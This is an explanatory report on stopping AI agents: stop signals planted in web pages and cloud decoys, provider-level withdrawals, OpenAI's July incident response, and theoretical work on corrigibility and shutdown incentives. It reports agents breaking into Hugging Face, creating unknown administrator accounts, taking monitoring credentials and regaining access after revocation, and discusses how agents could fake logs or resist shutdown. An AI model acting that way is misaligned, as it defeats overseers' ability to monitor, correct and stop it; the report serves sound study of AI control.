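KillBench has four types of agent. The default agent reads pages as text, and the multimodal agent can also use images. The third type is prepared to withstand stop signals, and the fourth runs on an uncensored model. The first three types each run on four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B), and the uncensored agent runs on one, for a total of 13 combinations.

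All the agents face the same four signals: an order written by hand, a legal notice, AutoGuard's text and an optimised string. The optimised string looks like gibberish to a person. An algorithm composes it by calculating which characters push a model towards refusing. The signals stay the same across tasks and models, and each appears on the second page the agent opens.

The main measure is the conditional halt rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent halted as soon as it first encountered the signal, excluding runs it had already refused on its own. If the agent refuses 40 of 100 runs before it sees the signal and halts at the signal in 30, the rate is 30/60, or 50 per cent. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 30 per cent, but that includes 40 runs the signal had no chance to affect. Counting every refusal would give 70 per cent and wrongly attribute the model's own refusals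 to the signal.

Correcting for the runs a model refuses by itself can make a large difference. In the bias scenario, the order halted the default agent on GPT-5.2 in only 36 per cent of all 50 runs. But the model had already refused 62 per cent by itself, and the order halted 18 of the remaining 19.

"Immediately" means no later than one step after the signal appears. A refusal also counts only if the agent does not resume the task afterwards, since the harness may prompt the model again. The rule excludes an agent that stops gradually, but it allows one more action, and for some tasks a single click is enough to do the damage.

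Averaged over the 13 combinations, the conditional halt rate was 47.1 per cent for AutoGuard's text, 46.3 per cent for the order, 22.6 per cent for the legal notice and 3.7 per cent for the optimised string. The highest rate for a single combination was 98.11 per cent, for AutoGuard's text and the multimodal agent on Grok 4.3. The table gives the rates for the default agent beside the overall means.

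| Signal | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B | Mean of all 13 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard's text | 74.4% | 82.8% | 22.4% | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| Order | 89.4% | 96.6% | 20.4% | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| Legal notice | 27.9% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| Optimised string | 5.0% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of signal. The order stopped almost every agent running on GPT-5.2, but four in five running on Gemma carried on, so the average of 47.1 per cent describes neither model. The average also depends on the mix of agents. AutoGuard's text averaged about 57 per cent on the default agent and 70 per cent on the multimodal one, but the prepared and uncensored agents lowered the overall mean.

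AutoGuard's search gained less than one percentage point over a handwritten order. February's handwritten order had barely improved on no signal. The later order imitates an official message more elaborately, and the models are different, so either difference could explain the change. Whatever the reason, the case for stop signals no longer depends on AutoGuard in particular.

The comparison between the order and the legal notice is weaker evidence about the separate effects of orders and reasons than it seems. Lee and Park intended the notice to work through its legal content, but it also includes an instruction for AI systems to stop. Still, the notice worked best on GPT-5.2, the model that most often refused harmful tasks unprompted, as would be expected if it worked partly by giving the model a reason.

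The effective signals seem to work because the agent understands them. Lee and Park's optimised string halted only about 14 per cent of runs, even in matching conditions on the model they had computed it for, and the agent's written reasoning never mentioned the string in those runs. By contrast, when the default agent halted at AutoGuard's text, its reasoning cited that text in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. A model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why it stopped, and Lee and Park used another model to classify them without checking its judgements against a person's. If understanding is what matters, this helps a defender, who can write a meaningful text without knowing which model will read it.

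Three of the four signals also have mean rates far above the 3.9 per cent that Khodayari and colleagues found for instructions already on websites, which suggests that careful design helps.

### Why 80.9 and 47.1 per cent are not comparable

The 80.9 per cent in the paper's February version and the 47.1 per cent in KillBench measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The February figure includes every explicit refusal in all runs, even those the agents would have made anyway. KillBench counts only immediate halts, and only in runs that the agent had not already refused.

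The difference in definition probably explains little of the gap. If the 13.2 per cent of runs that ended in refusal without a signal would also have done so with one, AutoGuard's text stopped the agent in 78 per cent of the remaining runs (67.7 of 86.8 percentage points). Late halts also add little, since the default agent halted late at AutoGuard's text in 1 to 8 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

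The agents and tasks matter more. KillBench includes the prepared agents, which the February test did not, and none of its four main models appeared in that test. The February experiments seem to have used a separate text for each scenario, while KillBench uses one throughout. That text was also much less effective in the five new scenarios. With the default agent on Qwen3.6, it halted about 12 per cent of runs in the SafeArena scenarios and about 74 per cent in the three for which Lee and Park first developed AutoGuard. With Gemma, the figures were about 5 and 37 per cent. These results are somewhat reassuring for a university worried about people collecting its staff's addresses, but a forum worried about harassment cannot assume that the same text will protect it.

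The two versions also measure different outcomes. The February version reports how often the attack succeeded, while KillBench reports whether the agent halted. An agent that keeps going may still fail at its task, so a halt rate of 47 per cent does not show that the other 53 per cent did damage.

### Tracebit's decoys

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an experiment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The firm built an account that looked like a real company's, with about 300 resources and enough security mistakes to allow ten kinds of attack. The firm gave each agent low-privilege access keys and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs, the account also contained a canary, a decoy password whose text the firm wrote to make the agent stop. Tracebit calls such a text a context bomb.

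The test covered five models in 152 runs, with and without the decoy text. Agents gained full administrator access in 57 per cent of runs without the decoy and 5 per cent with it. The share of runs in which they completed at least one attack fell from 91 to 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was the weakest at gaining that access and also the least affected by the decoy. The share of its runs with at least one completed attack fell from 80 to 22 per cent.

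A context bomb works mainly by mentioning a subject that the model or its provider will not touch, rather than by giving an order or a reason to doubt the task, as the signals in KillBench do. Mentions of dangerous biology stopped the American models, and mentions of topics that are politically sensitive in China stopped Chinese models served by Chinese companies. In many cases the effect was stronger when Tracebit added an urgent instruction to the agent. Provider filters may have caused some of these halts. In Tracebit's illustration, a run on a DeepSeek model ends with what looks like the provider's error message. The overall figures combine halts by the model with halts by the provider, so they do not show how many the models themselves caused.

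Tracebit sells the canaries and has since made context bombs an optional feature of them, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. It also chose the texts for the main test by trying many in a smaller simulated account and discarding most of them. Such screening makes sense for a defender who wants the best text, and the main test ran in a separate environment, so the result is not just a product of lucky selection. But it does not show how well a typical text would work. Tracebit notes that texts that work in a short prompt mostly fail in the middle of an attack, when the agent has already accumulated tens of thousands of tokens of other material.

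The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of finding a decoy, because the runs without the decoy text had no canary. A later experiment by the firm makes it unlikely that the canary alone caused the difference. All its runs included ordinary canaries, and the agents still reached an objective in 70 of the 71 runs that had no additional traps, though the models tested were somewhat different.

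An agent is more likely to read a defender's text in a cloud account than on a website, because an intruder looking for passwords has a good reason to open everything that resembles one, while the fraudster's agent can take the addresses it wants and leave. Tracebit's agents had to find the text on their own, so the fall from 57 to 5 per cent already accounts for any agents that missed it. The firm did not test uncensored models.

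### Traps that delay or divert

Other defensive texts are meant to waste an agent's time or mislead it. Mantis (2024), a system by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sets up decoy services containing prompt injections. According to Lee and Park, it traps attacking agents or strikes back at them. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) also mainly aims to disrupt agents that attack computer networks. An agent caught in such a trap may keep running for hours, whereas a kill switch is meant to stop it.

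Such traps may still protect the target. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine of them on seven models in 773 runs. With all nine in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 without them. The firm excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so the drop does not come from the halts it measured in July.

Individual traps had very different effects. One drew agents into cracking layers of encryption. It raised GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached it in all ten runs. Another was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and gave up early, and successful runs across four models fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. For the company under attack, that is almost as good as stopping the agent. But the agent can still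 try somebody else's account, which a stop signal is meant to prevent.

Tracebit also reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs. In July, by contrast, the strongest attackers were the easiest to stop. The likely reason is that the July texts triggered safety mechanisms, which the leading American companies have made sensitive, whereas the October traps depend on deceiving the agent, whose judgement improves with each generation. If that is right, traps will lose effectiveness faster than stop signals as AI improves.

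### Whether the agent reads the signal

The most practical objection is that the signal may not reach the agent. KillBench guarantees delivery, so its halt rates are upper bounds on what the same text would achieve against the same agents on a real website. If only 60 per cent of agents received the signal, AutoGuard's mean rate would fall from 47 per cent to about 28 per cent (0.6 × 0.47), and its best result from 98 to 59 per cent. The 60 per cent is an assumption, because neither version of the paper measures how many agents a signal would reach on the open web. The tests on real university and news pages do not measure this either, because Lee and Park inserted the signal into the text that the agent was about to receive.

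Defenders control how the signal is delivered, even though they cannot improve a stranger's model. The university can put the signal next to the addresses instead of in a distant footer, and repeat it on every page that leads to them. If each page independently had a 60 per cent chance of delivering the signal, an agent that opened three such pages would have a 94 per cent chance of receiving it (1 − 0.4³).

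In reality the chances are not independent, since an agent that misses the signal because of how it reads pages will probably miss it on every page. Text that a site hides from people may also be absent from the screenshot or outline that an agent works from. For this reason, Lee and Park made the signal visible in the Browser Use test. They suggest that site owners could put it in the footer, where few people would notice it, though some agents would miss it there too. A signal at the top of the page would reach more of these agents, but every human visitor would see a notice meant for machines.

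## The case for a switch held by whoever runs the system

A stop signal works only if the model obeys it, and some models obey far less often than others. In KillBench, the same order stopped almost every agent running on GPT-5.2, but four in five agents running on Gemma kept working. Anyone who needs to stop an agent reliably therefore has reason to look at what it needs to run: a harness, a model that replies, credentials, a network connection and electricity. People control all of these and can withdraw them whether or not the model would obey a stop signal.

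Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reaches this position from theoretical work on machines that resist shutdown. He argues that if nobody can guarantee a halt from inside the agent, the law should rely on layers outside the agent that do not need its cooperation. He wants several layers rather than a single switch because a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

### From the process to the power supply

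The smallest step is to end the agent's program. The conference organiser can do this in seconds, and so can a company that runs an agent on its own server. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says stopping a system within one building "could be trivially easy".

However, work the agent has already started can continue after the agent stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later or started a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent could even trigger further activity. The paper therefore recommends tracking what each agent starts, stopping that work too, and having an independent verifier check that it has ended. If the records are incomplete, responders may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure they have stopped everything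 the agent started. They also can't undo what has already happened elsewhere, such as the fraudster receiving his list of addresses.

Which program they end also matters. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's, so taking away the model may only delay the agent. Ending the harness stops it, but a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, Nguyen says, and may be spread over several computers.

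Revoking credentials leaves the program running but limits what it can reach. A credential is a password, key or token that gives an agent access to a service, and whoever issued it can cancel it. The cancellation takes effect once it reaches the services that accept the credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which cancelling one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including any the agent passed to sub-agents, so nobody would have to track down each sub-agent.

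*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking an agent's access may end its current session but leave its registration and its trusted status with other services intact, so an owner who wants to remove the agent must also delete its identity. An agent may also hold credentials that nobody knows about. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends credentials that expire after a set time, which, like a dead man's switch, cut off access without anyone having to act.

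The operator or the company hosting the server can also disconnect the agent from the network. This stops it from visiting websites or calling a model hosted elsewhere, but a model on the same machine can keep working with the data it already has. If neither will act, the authorities have to go through internet carriers, exchange points and data centres. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that this means reaching many private companies, and that the disconnection fails if a single connection is missed.

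The company that serves the model can close one customer's account without affecting other customers, or withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawing the model stops every agent that depends on it and cannot switch to another, and the June case below suggests that this takes hours at most. Neither measure affects copies on machines the company does not control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it and runs it on rented computers. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build, but the developer cannot stop the resulting agent.

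Closing a data centre stops everything inside it, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the agent. Its operator can do this directly. If the operator refuses or can't be reached, a court could order the shutdown, but that takes time. Cutting the electricity from outside is the last resort, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. Even if they could, backup power might keep the machines running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent cases. If the agent can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can find it, cutting the power is unlikely to help.

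### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and later withdrew both on a federal order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It was an export-control measure that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

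Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the background. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same, and that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute was about whether to stop the models, and nobody doubted that Anthropic could do so.

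The withdrawal shows the main strength of a switch held by the provider. It worked without customers' agreement and didn't depend on agents understanding or obeying anything. Such a switch can also be blunt. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems also lost it, and a legal commentary on Mondaq notes that British customers had no warning.

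Restoring access took much longer than removing it. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the episode still affected users after the models returned.

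Critics of kill switches worry about this kind of disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that business processes built on a model could fail overnight, and a switch used too readily could cause economic harm. A provider's contract may offer customers little protection. Standard terms quoted by Mondaq let Anthropic suspend a service the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses.

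One reply is that customers can prepare. The same commentary advises them to keep AI out of critical processes where possible and to have another provider or a manual procedure ready. The software company Notion had a fallback in June. By the next morning, it had disabled Fable 5 in its product and switched custom agents that used the model to Claude Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) classifies the interruption as minor, although it lasted more than 18 days.

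Notion's fallback came from the same provider, though, and it worked because the order covered only two models. If the order had shut down the whole provider, Notion would have needed a different fallback. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller firms would suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

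When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI controlled the models, the harness and the servers, which put it in a much stronger position than most organisations. According to Perez, there were about 1,200 agents, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 is detailed enough to reconstruct the company's response fairly exactly.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
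|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
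| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI leads to a new investigation. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation completely and finds evidence linking it to Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped. |
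| 25 July | OpenAI stops all remaining training and use of the main model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the same family and shut it down. |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came about eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet. Staff took another five and a half hours to begin shutting down the runs, and they didn't shut down the last version they found until ten days after the alert. During those five and a half hours, agents continued to extend their access inside OpenAI's systems, and one completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began, which illustrates Wiener's point about speed.

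Most of the delay was in recognising the danger. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

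Ending the runs was also not enough. Staff had to terminate six workloads and remove 22 administrator accounts, all created by the models, and sharply restrict the research environment's outside connections. The accounts are an example of access that nobody knew to revoke. OpenAI had already tried revoking access on 5 July, but the agents found another way out within days.

Meanwhile Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by revoking and replacing the affected credentials and tightening the controls on its computing clusters, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But it could not end the agents' runs at OpenAI, which identified itself as the source only five days after the disclosure, as The Record reported. For three days, OpenAI did not know that it needed to use its switch, even though Hugging Face had already noticed the attack.

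OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

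Better monitoring still misses some attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures may not match the monitoring's performance on ordinary misbehaviour. Still, a switch that waits for an alert would not have been used against those 20 attacks.

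The July agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that can interfere with monitoring might keep people from realising they should stop it. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could send false logs to its operator, attack the computers that carry out a shutdown order, or persuade the people in charge not to give one.

Defenders of the switch can reply that this is a reason to keep its controls out of the agent's reach. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes preventing agents from modifying the controls or the records. OpenAI recommends several independent safeguards, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. The safeguards have to be independent in practice, and in July the agents could reach the monitoring tool's credentials from the environment it monitored.

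### Kill switches for sale

Several companies now sell tools for stopping agents, most of which work by ending processes, revoking credentials or cutting network access. The security company CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can terminate an agent where it is running, prevent it from restarting and block its access to the company network, according to Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an Agent Kill Switch that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

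These are the companies' own descriptions of products they want to sell. The mechanisms are plausible, since system administrators routinely stop processes and block credentials. The claim about evasion is harder to accept without an independent test, especially after OpenAI's agents created accounts that its staff did not know about.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a more basic criticism to Cybernews: "The hard part isn't stopping an agent – it's knowing which one to stop". A company may have hundreds of agents using the same model and the same employee's password. According to IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, advises companies to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity. They can then withdraw one agent's access without disrupting the rest. This takes work in advance, but it would make a commercial kill switch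 much more useful.

Even a perfect product of this kind works only on agents its owner controls, so the university could use it on its own agents but not on the fraudster's.

### Agents outside anyone's control but their operator's

The fraudster with an open-weight model is the hardest case for this approach, because he doesn't depend on a model provider and doesn't need credentials to read a public staff page. His internet provider could disconnect him and the police could seize his computer, but someone would have to identify him first.

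Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, so anyone who wanted to switch it all off would first have to find it. Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a kill switch works. That may be true if the switch has to stop every possible agent, but stopping one known agent on one known server requires far less.

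Mondaq also notes that third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI systems, so providers can reach most of them. The data centres' share could shrink as open-weight models improve. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security suggests in IT Brew that companies use familiar security measures to keep out agents that no provider controls. Hugging Face failed to keep out OpenAI's agents in July, although it then detected and contained the intrusion. Even when such measures work, the agent can try somewhere else.

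### Who decides to use it

*What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that a large AI system runs on many servers, with backup systems to keep it going if some fail. The phrase "kill switch" wrongly suggests one machine and one button, and it leaves out the people who must decide. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that lawmakers have left unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

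Perez uses a death on an escalator to show that these questions arise even when the button is simple. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station. People passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator, and he died ten days later. Anyone present had the authority to press the button, and pressing it would have been safe. People have more reason to hesitate over shutting down an AI model that many businesses rely on, because the authority to do so may be in dispute and a mistaken shutdown can be costly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had both the authority and the means to stop the evaluation, and decided to let it run.

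Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. This probably overstates how rarely people intervene, since incidents stopped early enough may never be reported. He also relied on two language models to classify the cases. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could often have intervened but lacked clear legal authority, while with vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means of stopping the system were mostly missing.

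## The case that a switch works only on an agent willing to be stopped

An operator can take away an agent's model, credentials or power without its agreement, but only if the agent doesn't interfere with those controls. A more capable agent than those that broke into Hugging Face might use hidden accounts or stolen credentials to keep itself running. Some computer scientists and philosophers therefore argue that no switch is dependable unless the agent is willing to be switched off. They have tried to work out, mostly with mathematics, what could make an agent willing.

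### Why most goals give a reason to stay on

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the basic argument in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), he held that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent adopts because it helps with something else. The agent needs no survival instinct because, as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

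Suppose the conference organiser's agent cared only about making its list of linguists as long as possible. Any interruption before the last name would leave the list shorter, so the agent would have a reason to avoid interruptions. The same would be true if it cared only about booking flights or proving theorems. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, and that what helps with one may harm another. An agent that wants a complete list may also want to respect the organiser's wishes. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs those goals, which Omohundro's argument does not settle. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats resistance as inevitable, but the designer still has to make sure that the agent has the second goal and that it outweighs the first.

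### Corrigibility and two repairs that fail

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out what a designer should aim for in a paper called "Corrigibility". Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their requirements for a corrigible agent:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
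- It does not press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own, and an agent that does nothing meets the first four. Meeting them all at once is hard, and Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how two obvious fixes fail.

One fix is to give the agent a large reward for shutting down. But if the reward exceeds what the agent can earn by doing its task, it has a reason to cause its own shutdown even when nothing is wrong, and its owner gets nothing from it.

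The other repair is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. The agent receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected to receive for carrying on, so it should neither seek the button nor avoid it. Carey shows that a trivial advantage can upset this balance. Suppose the agent expects 10 points whether or not somebody stops it, but could get 10.01 by dismantling the button and using the parts. It would dismantle the button, but would leave it alone if it stood to lose 0.01 points by dismantling it. A safety measure should not depend on such a small difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and his co-authors could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

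### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the agent is unsure what people want and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it. Their game has one human and one robot, whose only aim is to do what is best for the human. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

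Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The human can tell which, and the robot can't. On average, the robot's two main options are worth:

acting at once = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 2 more because the human stops the action in the one case in ten where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

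Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at rate e in both cases, she wrongly stops a good action with probability e and wrongly allows a bad one with probability e:

deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

The value of deferring falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A robot that expects the human to err 10 per cent of the time still defers, because deferring is worth 7.9. At 25 per cent it is worth only 6.25, so the robot bypasses her. Needless stops account for 9 of the 11 points of loss. In this example, the robot therefore has more reason to bypass an overseer who keeps halting good work than one who sometimes misses a bad action.

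The threshold also depends on how confident the robot is. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent instead of 10, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to somebody who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good will not defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. However, a robot that is wrongly certain would not defer either.

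A single error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people err less when more is at stake, so they would miss a loss of 20 less often than they would block a gain of 10. There is still a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

The result rests on some large assumptions. The robot must aim at the human's good, and she must choose in line with her own preferences. There is only one decision, and her choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

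*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxed the earlier assumption that the human sees everything that matters. In its model, the human and the AI each have private information, and giving either one more information can make the AI defer less to the human.

### When the robot misunderstands what people value

Carey's main objection is that the robot defers only because it believes the human's order is evidence about value. If its programmers made a mistake in how it represents human preferences, it may draw the wrong conclusion from the order.

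His example is a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the human prefers. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the system read the −50 as +54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The error coincides with the harmful case 5 per cent of the time, so the human loses 2.5 points on average from it. Since she can never gain more than 2, she is better off not using the system. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty system still values the risky action more highly.

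Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route on which nobody can press the button, it takes it, and the expected loss returns.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can rigorously verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, so the agent still has to be willing to be stopped, but the designers have less to get right. This matters more for language models than for his robots, because training shapes what a model treats as valuable and nobody can check the result line by line.

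### Learning that interruptions do not distort

A switch can also affect what an agent learns. Suppose a delivery robot learns by trial and error, and staff often stop it in one corridor because children play there. If it records that trips through the corridor earn little reward, it may learn to avoid the place where people stop it.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016). According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the paper treats a press of the switch as an interruption that temporarily forces different behaviour on the agent. Orseau and Armstrong showed that, if interruptions are limited in how often they occur, some learning methods still learn the behaviour that would be best for the task without interruptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that one such method, Q-learning, behaves as if it will always act optimally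 in future. The robot therefore values the corridor by the reward it could get there if nobody stopped it.

This result concerns training, and a web agent's model does not normally change its parameters while browsing. It would become relevant if an operator trained the next version on past runs. An operator who rewarded only completed tasks could unintentionally teach an agent to ignore whatever had halted it, including stop signals.

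### Thornley's theorem and what it leaves out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the shutdown problem a stricter form in 2024, in an argument that Thorstad sets out in detail. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and that it does not care about tampering with the button in itself.

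From these assumptions he proves that an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause it. For example, say staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4, and somebody will press the button with probability 0.5. The expected value is 7 if the agent leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it reduces the probability to 0.1, and 4.6 if it raises the probability to 0.9. The agent will therefore try to reduce the probability, and would do so even if staying on were worth only slightly more than shutdown.

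One solution is to build an agent that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others tested this idea by training simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as they could in a run of a given length, and for choosing the length at random. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's design makes agents less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could reach with the extra steps. An organiser whose agent abandoned her list halfway for no reason would probably not use it again. The loss might be acceptable for a system dangerous enough to need the protection, so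 the dispute is partly about how common such systems will be.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it defies them. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfect and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

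That reply is strongest for the disasters Thorstad has in mind. An urgent human request is good evidence that something terrible is about to happen, but much weaker evidence that copying a list of email addresses is wrong.

### Putting shutdown above the task

Nayebi more directly ranks obedience above everything else. He proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five of Soares's requirements across a broad class of situations, including some where the agent can tamper with the reward. He therefore gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task.

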